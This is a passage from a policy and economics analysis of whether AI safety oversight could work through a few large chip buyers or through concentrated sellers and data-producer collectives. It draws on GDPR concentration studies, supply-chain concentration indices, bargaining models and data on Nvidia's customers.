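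Buyer concentration makes such lobbying easier, since five companies can agree on their demands more readily than five hundred can. It also means that the regulator learns most of what it knows from the firms it regulates, a problem that Stigler's theory doesn't depend on. Suppose all five tell the regulator that they cannot distinguish a training run from other work on their clusters. A regulator with no engineers of its own and no sixth company to ask may base the rule on that answer. Vipra and Korinek warn that the sums at stake in AI could push lobbying and regulatory capture above their current levels, which they already consider substantial.

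The regulator could reduce this dependence by checking the buyers' reports against chip deliveries and power use, as the previous section described. It would still need technical staff who can test the buyers' explanations of what happens on their clusters.

### Fewer customers for suppliers

High compliance costs may lead some small buyers to sell themselves to larger ones. In *Mergers that Harm Sellers* (2018), Scott Hemphill and Nancy Rose explain how a merger of buyers can hurt suppliers even if the merged company buys just as much as before. A supplier bargaining with one buyer relies on being able to sell to the other, and the merger removes that option.

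Suppose a data contractor can complete one project for either of two developers. The project is worth 100 to the first developer and 80 to the second, and the contractor's best alternative outside AI would pay 30. While the developers compete, the contractor can get at least 80. If they merge and split the gain evenly with the contractor, it gets 65, halfway between 30 and 100. The project goes ahead either way, so a regulator that looked only for lower output would see no harm.

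Hemphill and Rose argue that antitrust law should treat this loss of competition as a harm even without proof that consumers pay more. The merged developer also now pays less than a newcomer would have to offer, which could entrench it. The weak position that lowers the contractor's pay would also make it accept an audit, so a policy that relies on buyer power to enforce safety terms would reduce what suppliers earn unless something protects their income.

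### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some evidence on whether digital regulation favors large firms. Since 25 May 2018, regulators have been able to fine companies up to 4 percent of their global revenue for breaking its rules on personal data. The law affected the vendors that websites use for advertising, visitor statistics and video, because many of them collect data about the sites' visitors.

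In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites through the rest of that year. Their software opened each home page as if from France and recorded which vendors the browser contacted. It scanned the sites once in the two days before enforcement began and 13 times afterwards. Within a week, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4.

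| Change from just before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site, all types | −15% | Back to earlier level |
| Concentration, all types | +17% | Back to earlier level |
| Vendors per site, advertising | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Concentration rose because sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. Asking visitors for consent made no difference, so Johnson and colleagues attribute the change to the websites' choices rather than their users'. A site may have kept Google because its product was better or because it seemed legally safer. Something similar could happen in AI, though that goes beyond what the study found. A cloud company that is liable for its customers' conduct may prefer a few well-known developers to many unfamiliar ones.

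It is harder to tell how long the effect lasted. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, because the law also applies to foreign sites that target Europeans. Vendor use had been growing before the law took effect, so a return to the old level could hide a lasting reduction. Regulators also fined nobody in this market until the end of 2020, and sites may have relaxed once they noticed the lack of fines.

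Other research partly supports this. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, cites a second study in which the largest technology companies gained market share in advertising and analytics. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and estimates that the law reduced weekly visits by about 10 percent after 18 months. The smallest sites suffered most, although nearly a quarter of all sites gained.

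*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024), by contrast, found no rise in concentration. It compared 67 publishers in the EU with 227 outside it from May 2017 to December 2019. Tracking software became more common in both groups, but each EU publisher had about four fewer trackers than it would have had without the law, a reduction of 14.79 percent. The cuts fell on large tracker providers. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), which examined apps in the UK version of Google's app store, likewise found the same few tracking companies about as widespread after the law as before.

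Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Outside advertising, the increase that Johnson and colleagues measured disappeared within about six months, so a study that averages over the following 20 months could easily miss it. The samples also differ, and some publishers in Miller and colleagues' control group may have changed their practices as a precaution. *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, an April 2026 review of web tracking research, says only that the GDPR "may have" increased concentration in online advertising.

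The best-supported conclusion is that the GDPR sharply increased concentration, but that the increase mostly faded, lasting longer in advertising. Because the GDPR covers small companies as well as large ones, this is better evidence about broad rules than about duties that apply only to the largest buyers.

### Protecting smaller firms

The obvious reply to the fixed-cost argument is to exempt small firms. Narechania and Sitaraman put the price of an H100 accelerator at $40,000, so a company with 20,000 of them has spent $800 million. A $20 million compliance bill is 2.5 percent of that, and is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. The bill would be a larger share of costs for a developer that rents chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 70 million chip-hours in the previous section's example would cost $140 million, and the same bill would add 14 percent.

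A regulator that exempts buyers below a threshold loses sight of them. A company with 19,000 accelerators would escape a threshold of 20,000, yet it could finish the same training run only about eight days later than a company with 20,000. A rule that named the five largest buyers would miss more. If those five took 90 percent of a million accelerators, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for five clusters of 20,000. Setting a low threshold for reporting and a higher one for audits would reduce what the regulator misses, but would place some burden on medium-sized firms.

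Small firms could also share auditors. If forty developers with budgets of $50 million each split the cost of one $20 million office, each would pay $500,000, or 1 percent of its budget. One office could plausibly run the same standard tests on forty models, but it could not inspect security at forty companies as thoroughly as at one. A mistake in a shared test would affect every model tested with it. Vipra and Korinek warn that developers who evaluate each other's models might agree to be lenient, and an auditor owned jointly by the developers would face the same temptation. They also want competition regulators to clarify which safety agreements between developers are legal, which small firms would need to know before pooling their audits.

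Public computing capacity would reduce developers' dependence on the large cloud companies. Narechania and Sitaraman favor a publicly run cloud and point to a supercomputer that Japan was building for AI companies. They are wary of the US plan for a National AI Research Resource because the government might buy the computing power from the dominant cloud companies and strengthen them further.

Subsidies for private computing have limits too. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one AI provider and two competing firms that adapt its model with their own data. In this analysis, subsidizing the computing power used for adaptation benefits consumers only when computing and data preparation costs are already low. The result concerns adapting existing models, so it doesn't settle whether public clusters would help a new developer train one from scratch.

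A public cluster creates a blind spot for oversight unless its operator keeps the same records as private cloud companies. The government would be checking its own service and might be reluctant to turn away developers it had set out to help.

Nondiscrimination duties conflict most directly with using buyers as gatekeepers. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that the law could require cloud companies to accept all customers at uniform, published prices, and chip makers to treat customers equally while chips are scarce. A cloud company can't both accept everyone and refuse developers that fail a safety audit. The law would need an exception for safety, which the company could abuse to shut out a competitor. An independent body could decide who has failed, but until it ruled, either a risky developer would keep its access or a safe one would lose it.

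Narechania and Sitaraman consider nondiscrimination rules harder to enforce than structural separation, which bans a company from certain lines of business. In 1906, for example, the US Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. A similar separation between cloud computing and AI models would improve oversight in one respect, because a cloud company with no models of its own would have less reason to go easy on a favored developer or to invent safety objections against a rival. But the rule would not cover a company that builds data centers only for its own models, because it would have no cloud business to separate.

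## The case for working through sellers instead

A rule that covers only the largest buyers misses the rest, and extending it to all buyers burdens the small ones. Placing the duties on sellers could avoid both problems, because chip makers' delivery records cover buyers of all sizes and small buyers would have no paperwork to do.

A regulator can use chip sellers as a chokepoint because few companies make chips. Writers, musicians and other suppliers of data are too numerous and mostly too weak for this, so the proposal is to let them bargain as a group and set their own conditions.

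### Concentration along the supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected an HHI for most layers of the AI supply chain, from models to minerals. When a source lumps small suppliers together, Akimitsu counts them in the market total but doesn't square their combined share, so the resulting index is a minimum. For example, if two firms hold 40 and 30 percent of a market and the source doesn't break down the rest, the index is 1,600 + 900 = 2,500. If one firm held the rest, it would be 3,400.

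| Layer | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Top firm, 19% | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 |
| Cobalt refining | China, 79% | 6,241 |
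| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |

Advanced packaging joins processor and memory chips into a working accelerator. Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators, but puts one firm's share at about 86 percent, which alone would contribute 7,396 to the index. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) similarly puts Nvidia's share of graphics chips for AI above 80 percent, and cites TSMC's statement that its technology goes into 99 percent of the world's AI accelerators.

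Concentration rises toward minerals partly because Akimitsu measures the chip steps by firm and the minerals by country, and a country can have many competing refineries. Frontier model developers score about 490 by firm but about 5,539 by country, almost the same as cobalt mining. The rise from cloud computing to packaging and lithography isn't affected, because all those figures are for firms.

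The cloud figure is also a weak measure of buyer concentration. It is based on revenue from cloud services, so it leaves out the accelerators that Google and Meta buy or build for their own use. A few companies could buy most of the chips even though the cloud market scores only 1,410.

### What a regulator could do upstream

Akimitsu draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe two ways for a state to use a central point in a network. It can deny others access or gather information from what passes through. The companies furthest up the AI supply chain are well placed to deny access but poorly placed to gather information. ASML knows which factories have its machines, but those factories also make chips for phones. TSMC knows who ordered an accelerator, but not who will train a model on it.

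Upstream records are more useful for checking how many chips exist, since TSMC's would include the accelerators that cloud companies design for themselves.

Raising the price of an input far upstream would achieve little. Akimitsu uses the standard result that a small rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. If gallium made up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, tripling its price would add only 0.2 percent. Cutting off the gallium could stop production altogether, but for careful and careless developers alike.

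Competition law offers some finer tools. In *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua apply the law's four main parts to computing power: control of mergers, abuse of a dominant position, agreements between competitors, and state aid. They think breaches are easier to correct in computing power than in data or talent. An authority can order a company to share or sell chips, but engineers can quit if it tries to transfer them to a competitor.

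*Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield, 2023), a later version of the argument, describes Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs. Nvidia promised to keep Arm neutral towards Nvidia's competitors, but the European Commission found the promise inadequate and opened an in-depth investigation. The US and UK authorities also opposed the deal, and Nvidia gave up. Belfield points out that one authority's refusal can stop such a merger worldwide, because the companies can rarely exclude their business in one country from the deal.

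Regulators can't use merger control when companies grow without buying each other. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) examined 25 leading companies in the AI supply chain and found that consolidation at each stage came mainly from natural growth. In 2025 the OECD still described enforcement in AI infrastructure as limited.

Competition law also has a different aim from safety oversight. The closest link between the two in Belfield and Hua's article is an agreement among companies to build security features into AI chips, which can be lawful if it doesn't shut out new entrants. Most other uses of competition law would aim to bring in more suppliers, which would weaken the chokepoint. Akimitsu's remedies, such as new refineries outside China, would have the same effect. Anyone who wants to oversee AI through a few sellers therefore has a reason to keep new ones out, and relying on a few buyers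 creates a similar incentive to keep the number of buyers small.

### Sellers in other countries

The most concentrated layers are divided among the Netherlands, Taiwan and China. Akimitsu concludes that antitrust authorities can't reach them, since no merger review can create a second maker of advanced lithography machines. The Arm case suggests this is a little too strong, because American and EU authorities helped stop the sale of a British company. But they were blocking a change the companies had proposed. To make a foreign company report its deliveries year after year, a regulator would need cooperation from that company's government or a threat, such as cutting off access to the regulator's own market.

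Using a chokepoint can also encourage others to develop alternatives. China required export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. According to Akimitsu, companies have since announced projects to recover gallium in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, Korea and the United States. The projects need no new mines because alumina refineries already handle material that contains gallium. Lithography machines are far harder to replace, so that chokepoint should last longer.

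Even full cooperation between the American, Dutch and Taiwanese governments would leave gaps. The OECD cites an estimate that Huawei had 28 percent of the Chinese market for AI accelerators in 2025 and Nvidia had 54 percent. In Akimitsu's data, Chinese organizations released 79 of that year's 164 frontier models and American ones released 68. Obligations on American buyers would also miss most of the Chinese developers, so these gaps are not a reason to work through buyers instead.

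### Organizing weak sellers

In the 1950s the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that strong buyers tend to lead to strong sellers, and vice versa, which he called countervailing power. For instance, workers facing a large employer form a union, and farmers facing a large food processor form a cooperative. According to AAI (2024), a white paper from the American Antitrust Institute, the idea has inspired exceptions to US antitrust law for certain industries. Without an exception, independent sellers who agree on a price risk prosecution as a cartel.

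Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue for collective bargaining by journalists, researchers, artists and even ordinary users. Information is so cheap to copy that competition pushes its price towards zero. They argue that AI makes this worse by extracting more value from whatever is public, and that most of the gain goes to companies with the capital to exploit it. They propose that producers pool their rights in organizations they trust, which would negotiate with AI companies. The terms could include limits on how a company uses models trained on their information, reporting requirements and future payments.

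The plan needs legal protection. Vincent and colleagues ask competition authorities in the United States, Canada and Europe to confirm that such groups are lawful, or to create "safe harbors", rules that shield a defined kind of conduct. They add that US states may be able to help, since federal antitrust law exempts some state-authorized conduct.

A bill in the US Congress, the Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026, would let one small group of sellers, independent musicians, negotiate as a group with AI developers and large music platforms, or jointly refuse to license their recordings. It covers owners of recordings who earned less than $1 million from licensing in the previous year or count as small businesses, according to PolicyRisk's *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026*. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee on May 21, 2026, and Legilist's *Protect Working Musicians Act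 of 2026* (2026) lists no later step.

A joint refusal has little force if the developer can use the recordings anyway. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to consider letting rights holders negotiate payment collectively, but not to decide when a developer needs a license. It also states the administration's view that training on copyrighted material is lawful, but leaves the question to the courts. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI on this point in September 2026. If the courts agree, sellers could still withhold unpublished material or block a developer's software from their websites, but they would lose most of their leverage over work that is already public.

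### When a sellers' group raises output

A sellers' group can correct the damage a single buyer does, or add damage of its own. The worked example from the first section shows both. Sellers offered L units at a price of 10 + L/2, and the last unit was worth 70 − L to the buyer. The single buyer bought 30 units at 25 each.

Suppose the sellers form a group and bargain for a higher price. At any price p, they are willing to supply 2 × (p − 10) units and the buyer wants 70 − p. The two sides trade the smaller amount. Rémi Avignon and colleagues call this the short-side rule in *Markups, Markdowns, and Bargaining in a Vertical Supply Chain*.

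| Price | Units traded | Buyer's gain | Sellers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 900 | 225 | 1,125 |
| 30 | 40 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 30 | 450 | 675 | 1,125 |
| 46 | 24 | 288 | 720 | 1,008 |

Up to a price of 30, the group raises output, as the price floor did in the first section. Beyond 30, the buyer cuts its orders. At 40, the buyer orders the same 30 units as before the group existed but pays the sellers 450 more for them. The sellers do best at 46, where output is below that level. A group that cares only about its members' income therefore has a reason to raise the price well past the point where doing so helps anyone else.

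Demirer and Rubens (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power*, generalize this. They measure the buyer's bargaining power from 0 to 1 and calculate the level at which the two sides' power cancels out and output is highest. In the example, that level is two-thirds, the buyer's share of the total gain at a price of 30. A stronger sellers' group raises output if buyers have more power than this and lowers it if they have less. For US construction workers the best level is 0.42, so a union could bargain a good deal before it reduced employment. For Chinese tobacco farming it is 0.92, so a farmers' cooperative would probably reduce output.

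The side with less bargaining power can still account for most of a market's lost output. In the Texas coal market, Demirer and Rubens found that power companies had most of the bargaining power, at 0.75 on average. They still attributed 74.9 percent of the lost output to the coal mines' power, because the best level of bargaining power for the power companies was even higher in most pairs of companies.

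The difference comes largely from how steeply sellers' costs rise compared with how quickly demand falls. The price of data that already exists doesn't rise as the buyer buys more, so buying less wouldn't hold it down. A group of sellers that charges for each use can then only reduce use or shift profit from the developer to the sellers. If the group sells a whole archive for a flat fee that the developer is willing to pay, the fee only shifts profit.

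New material is different, because a higher price can persuade more people to write, record or label it. This is the better argument for Vincent and colleagues' plan. Demirer and Rubens leave such effects on investment out of their model, so their results don't show how large the benefit would be.

### Payment or safety

Vincent and colleagues expect collective bargaining to make AI safer as well as fairer. Groups could limit how companies use models, and could hold back some of their data to test models that have never seen it. Developers that negotiate for data should also know more about what their models were trained on than developers that scrape it. So far, however, sellers' actual demands have had little to do with dangerous capabilities.

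The musicians' bill is about "fair compensation", according to *Congresswoman Ross Introduces Legislation to Support Independent Musicians and Ensure Fair Negotiations* (Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, 2026). Publishers have asked for transparency. *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (Stan, 2026) reported that 300 of them were lobbying for fines of up to $53,000 per violation for AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that hide who they are. By November, 131 organizations had backed the Senate version, according to *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (News/Media Alliance, 2026). The TRAIN Act would let copyright holders see training records to find out whether a developer had used their work.

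These two bills could help a regulator somewhat, because scraping is otherwise hard to detect. But they would show where a model's data came from, not whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

Sellers have a reason to prefer money to safety tests. Suppose a developer will spend another $10 million on either fees to a group of 10,000 writers or outside safety tests. The fees are worth $1,000 to each writer. If the tests were worth 10 cents to each of 300 million people, they would be worth $30 million in total but only 10 cents to each writer. The group's representatives would serve its members well by taking the fees. Groups are more likely to insist on conditions that protect their members directly, such as a ban on imitating a singer's voice.

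The antitrust request most directly linked to slowing AI came from the buyers. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow development together, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But the administration is open to an exemption for rights holders who want to negotiate payment.

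Higher payments may not reach the people who do the work, either. The AAI paper warns that sellers who combine against a powerful buyer can then underpay their own workers and suppliers. A publishers' group could win a large fee from a developer and pass none of it on to journalists.

### The cost to small AI firms

Akimitsu's cost rule also roughly shows whom higher data prices would hurt. If licensed data makes up 5 percent of a large developer's costs, a 50 percent price rise adds 2.5 percent to its total costs. For a small company that adapts an existing model with specialist data, the share might be 30 percent, and the same price rise would add 15 percent. A flat fee would be even harder on small firms, for the same reason as a flat compliance bill. A large developer might welcome high prices that its smaller rivals couldn't pay.

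A group of sellers could instead charge every developer the same percentage of revenue. Large buyers would lose the discount they can get by playing weak sellers off against each other, so newcomers might buy on more equal terms than they do now. Vincent and colleagues go further and suggest a shared pool of data that is free to everyone except the market leaders. They also advise small AI companies to build relationships with particular groups and buy data suited to their own business.

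But small firms would depend on the group's goodwill. A large developer could offer a higher fee for exclusive access, and if the group represented most producers in a field, accepting would help shut out other developers. Lawmakers could make nonexclusive licensing a condition of the antitrust exemption, though the group would probably earn less.

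## Chips: how few the buyers are, and how much power they have

A rule on large chip buyers would cover most of the market only if a few companies buy most of the chips. It could change what chip makers do only if those companies have some power over Nvidia, and it would reach frontier AI only if the buyers control the computing power that developers use. Public data is good enough to estimate the number of large owners, but it is weaker on prices and on who uses the chips.

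### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public estimates of who owns AI computing power come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, converting each accelerator into a number of Nvidia H100s based on how many 8-bit operations it can perform per second. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

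The hyperscalers rarely disclose how many accelerators they buy, so Epoch AI starts by estimating how many chips each designer sold, mostly from revenue and average prices. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates. It then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts gave Meta about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center sales in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the portion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 percent. Epoch AI counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as theirs.

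The unit is based on peak speed, and chips with the same peak speed can perform quite differently in practice. The data omits the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design themselves, though Epoch AI says these are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's. There is no public breakdown of who owns roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power. In its newsletter, Epoch AI put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent, so the 71 percent figure is only approximate.

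Outsiders can make better estimates of a company's computing capacity when it discloses its power capacity, as the neocloud CoreWeave does. From that disclosure and some earlier chip counts, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. As a check, it applied the ratio of computing to power at a data center in Abilene, Texas, to CoreWeave's 850 megawatts, which gave 734,000. The two estimates share some assumptions, but they differ by only 6 percent, which is encouraging for a regulator that wants to check buyers' reports against their electricity use.

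### An HHI for computing power

Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists Epoch AI's figures for each of the five companies, which add up to about 14.25 million H100-equivalents. If that is 71 percent of the world total, the total was about 20 million. The rest of the table gives Epoch AI's estimates for CoreWeave and for xAI, the AI developer that has since merged with SpaceX.

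| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 2.8% | 8 |
| Total for these seven | 15.65 million | 78% | 1,265 |

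Even if the other 22 percent belonged to companies as large as CoreWeave, it would add only about 90 points, so the HHI lies between about 1,265 and 1,355. That is well below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

The result isn't sensitive to the estimates. Google's own TPU chips provide almost 4 million of its H100-equivalents (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Using the top of that interval raises the HHI by about 65 points. If the five companies own two-thirds of the total instead of 71 percent, the seven owners in the table contribute about 1,110 points to the HHI.

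The HHI is low despite the five companies' combined share of 71 percent because it depends on how they divide that share. Five equal owners with 71 percent between them would contribute only about 1,000 points. If Google and Microsoft merged, the HHI would rise by 875 to more than 2,100, although the combined share would still be 71 percent. If all five agreed to buy as one, an HHI that counted them as a single buyer would be above 5,000. The low HHI is therefore reassuring about prices only as long as the companies compete with each other.

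A regulator that only wants records could cover 78 percent of the world's AI computing power with reports from the seven companies in the table.

Nvidia's customers are less concentrated than the owners of all AI chips, because most of Google's computing power comes from TPUs. For 2025, Epoch AI attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta, 9 percent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 percent to Oracle. Those shares add only about 830 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, and no other customer was big enough to add many more.

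### The trend since 2025

Ownership estimates add up several years of purchases, so they are slow to reflect changes in who is buying. Nvidia's accounts are more current, and they divide data center revenue between hyperscale customers and a second group of AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises, which includes the neoclouds. The shares below come from two versions of a revenue table that Nvidia published in 2026, with the last row from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

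| Quarter ending | Hyperscale share, current classification | Hyperscale share, earlier classification |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 48% | 47% |
| October 2024 | 51% | 44% |
| April 2025 | 57% | 45% |
| October 2025 | 69% | 59% |
| January 2026 | 68% | 54% |
| April 2026 | 57% | 50% |
| July 2026 | 55% | n/a |
| October 2026 | 56% | n/a |

In the year to October 2026, hyperscale customers' share of sales fell from 69 to 56 percent. They still spent 71 percent more than a year earlier, but sales to everyone else nearly tripled. October 2025 was the highest point in the series, however, and the hyperscale share in October 2026 was still five points higher than in October 2024, so it is too early to conclude that the large buyers are permanently losing their position.

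The two columns differ because of one company. In mid-2026 Nvidia moved a customer into the hyperscale group, citing a change in the customer's business model, and revised its earlier figures to match. Comparing the tables shows that this customer bought $8.4 billion of data center equipment in the quarter to January 2026, or 13 percent of the total. Nvidia doesn't name the customer in its table. SpaceX is a plausible guess, since it has begun renting out its computing power.

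For that same quarter, Nvidia's finance chief said the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers accounted for a little over half of data center revenue. This matches the earlier classification, so the reclassified company was probably not one of the five. If so, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together bought less than 56 percent of Nvidia's data center products in October 2026, but nobody outside Nvidia knows the exact share.

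The rising ownership share that Epoch AI reports is compatible with this fall, because its data stops in December 2025 and includes the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. There is also some doubt about Nvidia's accounts. US securities regulators have begun an early-stage inquiry into them, according to media reports summarized in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry may end without charges.

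A quarterly count of new accelerators by final owner, including chips designed in-house, would show how concentrated buying is. The chip designers and the hyperscalers already have most of the data needed.

### Direct and indirect customers

Nvidia's regulatory filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them. Three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of revenue in the six months to July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Because the customers are unnamed, these figures do not establish that three hyperscalers bought 44 percent of Nvidia's output.

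A direct customer is a company that buys from Nvidia, and it may not be the final user, as Fortune (2025) noted. Large direct customers include Dell and Supermicro, which build the chips into servers and sell the servers. The company that ends up with the servers is an indirect customer. Nvidia has to estimate how much each indirect customer bought, using purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data.

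Chip makers' delivery records often stop at the server manufacturer, which weakens the case for relying on them. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its 2026 fiscal year came from customers based in Taiwan. Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of the data center portion of that revenue was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. A regulator would also need the server manufacturers' records to identify the end customers without relying on estimates.

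Some chips are illegally diverted at this point in the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, and most seem to have passed through server manufacturers or smaller Asian cloud companies. In a 2026 indictment, the US Justice Department accused several Supermicro employees of shipping at least $500 million worth of servers to China. Obligations on the five largest buyers would not cover any of this trade.

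### What Nvidia's margin shows

Nvidia's high profits suggest that a few buyers cannot dictate its prices. In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, it reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent, so products it sold for $100 cost it about $25. After research and other operating expenses, it had $67 left of every $100 in sales. Its gross margin rose slightly from 73.4 percent a year earlier, while revenue doubled.

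Large buyers pay only slightly less than small buyers for the same product. Epoch AI cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that hyperscalers pay about 5 to 10 percent less than neoclouds for servers with Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. This price difference is a more useful measure of large buyers' influence than Nvidia's high margin, because Nvidia might have charged even more without them.

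If half of all chips go to neoclouds at $100 and half to hyperscalers at $90, and the average margin is 74.8 percent, each chip costs Nvidia about $24 to supply. Nvidia's margin is then 76 percent on a sale to a neocloud and 73 percent on a sale to a hyperscaler, so even the largest discount in that range lowers the margin by less than three points.

The hyperscalers do not seem to get exclusive access to new products either. Blackwood (2026) reported in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, was first running at Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius.

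The scarcity of chips explains much of Nvidia's strength. According to Fortune (2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2026 that the company had enough supply to promise 70 percent growth for the following year, but that demand was much greater.

The large buyers would have more leverage if demand weakened. Nvidia expected the top five hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion on capital investment in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027 (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). If even two of them cut their orders sharply, Nvidia might not find enough other customers.

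To measure buyer power properly, a regulator would need the price each customer paid for the same product and any financing or priority that came with the deal. The contracts are private, but an antitrust agency could demand them.

### In-house chips as a threat

Google's threat to use its own accelerators instead of Nvidia's is clearly credible, since TPUs provide about four-fifths of its computing power.

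Google's TPUs also seem to be cheap. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Google paid about $6,000 per TPU in 2025, spending $12 to 13 billion on roughly 2 million. Nvidia's newer chips cost $30,000 to $40,000 or more and have about twice the peak speed of its older H100, while the average TPU in Google's fleet roughly matches one H100. By this rough comparison, Google paid less than half of Nvidia's price for the same peak speed, not counting the cost of designing the chips and writing software for them.

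The other hyperscalers are in a weaker position. Amazon designs its own chips too, but Nvidia still supplies most of its computing power. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that Amazon would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Microsoft and Meta make relatively few chips, and Oracle relies heavily on Nvidia. Even Google still buys from Nvidia, partly because it can't get enough TPUs, according to one analyst quoted by Epoch AI.

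The threat may have worked despite these purchases, since a company could have used it to win a discount. If in-house chips do provide leverage, Google should pay less than Oracle for the same Nvidia product, and the contract prices would show whether it does.

TPUs could soon put pressure on Nvidia more directly. Google used to keep all of them and rent them out, but Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth in late 2025 and early 2026 through Broadcom, Google's design partner. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to take 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026. If Google and Broadcom sold to more companies, every Nvidia customer would gain an alternative, including those that couldn't design their own chips.

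Google's TPUs provide about a fifth of the world's AI computing power but don't appear in Nvidia's records. A regulator could count them by requiring large owners, including Google, to report their chips, or by getting reports from Broadcom.

### Nvidia's support for smaller buyers

Nvidia has tried to prevent a few hyperscalers from dominating its market. It invests in neoclouds and helps them grow, which Epoch AI suggests may also reduce the hyperscalers' price advantage.

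Nvidia has committed $102 billion to leasing cloud and data center capacity, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). A neocloud that has Nvidia as a tenant can borrow more easily to buy Nvidia's chips. *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, also by Tunguz, reports that Nvidia held $101 billion of shares in its own customers and was waiting 60 days on average for payment, up from 45.

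Generous terms are a kind of price cut, so Nvidia's margin may overstate its power over these buyers. The extra 15 days of credit cost Nvidia only about 0.25 percent of the price, at an interest rate of 6 percent a year. The leases could be worth far more to a neocloud with no other tenant, but nobody outside the deals can estimate their value.

The growth in the number of buyers depends partly on this support. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that Nvidia would be "disciplined & selective" with it. The non-hyperscale share of data center revenue had just fallen from 45 to 44 percent. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, thinks squeezing the neoclouds would give leverage back to the hyperscalers. A one-point drop in one quarter is weak evidence for that, but the reasoning is sound.

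A neocloud that relies on Nvidia for chips, capital and rental income is unlikely to refuse a condition that Nvidia sets, so buyers and sellers are not fully separate places for a regulator to intervene. A regulator could use this dependence to reach many small buyers through Nvidia. But Nvidia would then be enforcing rules on customers in which it owns shares, and it might be lenient with them, as a cloud company might be with a developer it has invested in.

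### Nvidia as a buyer

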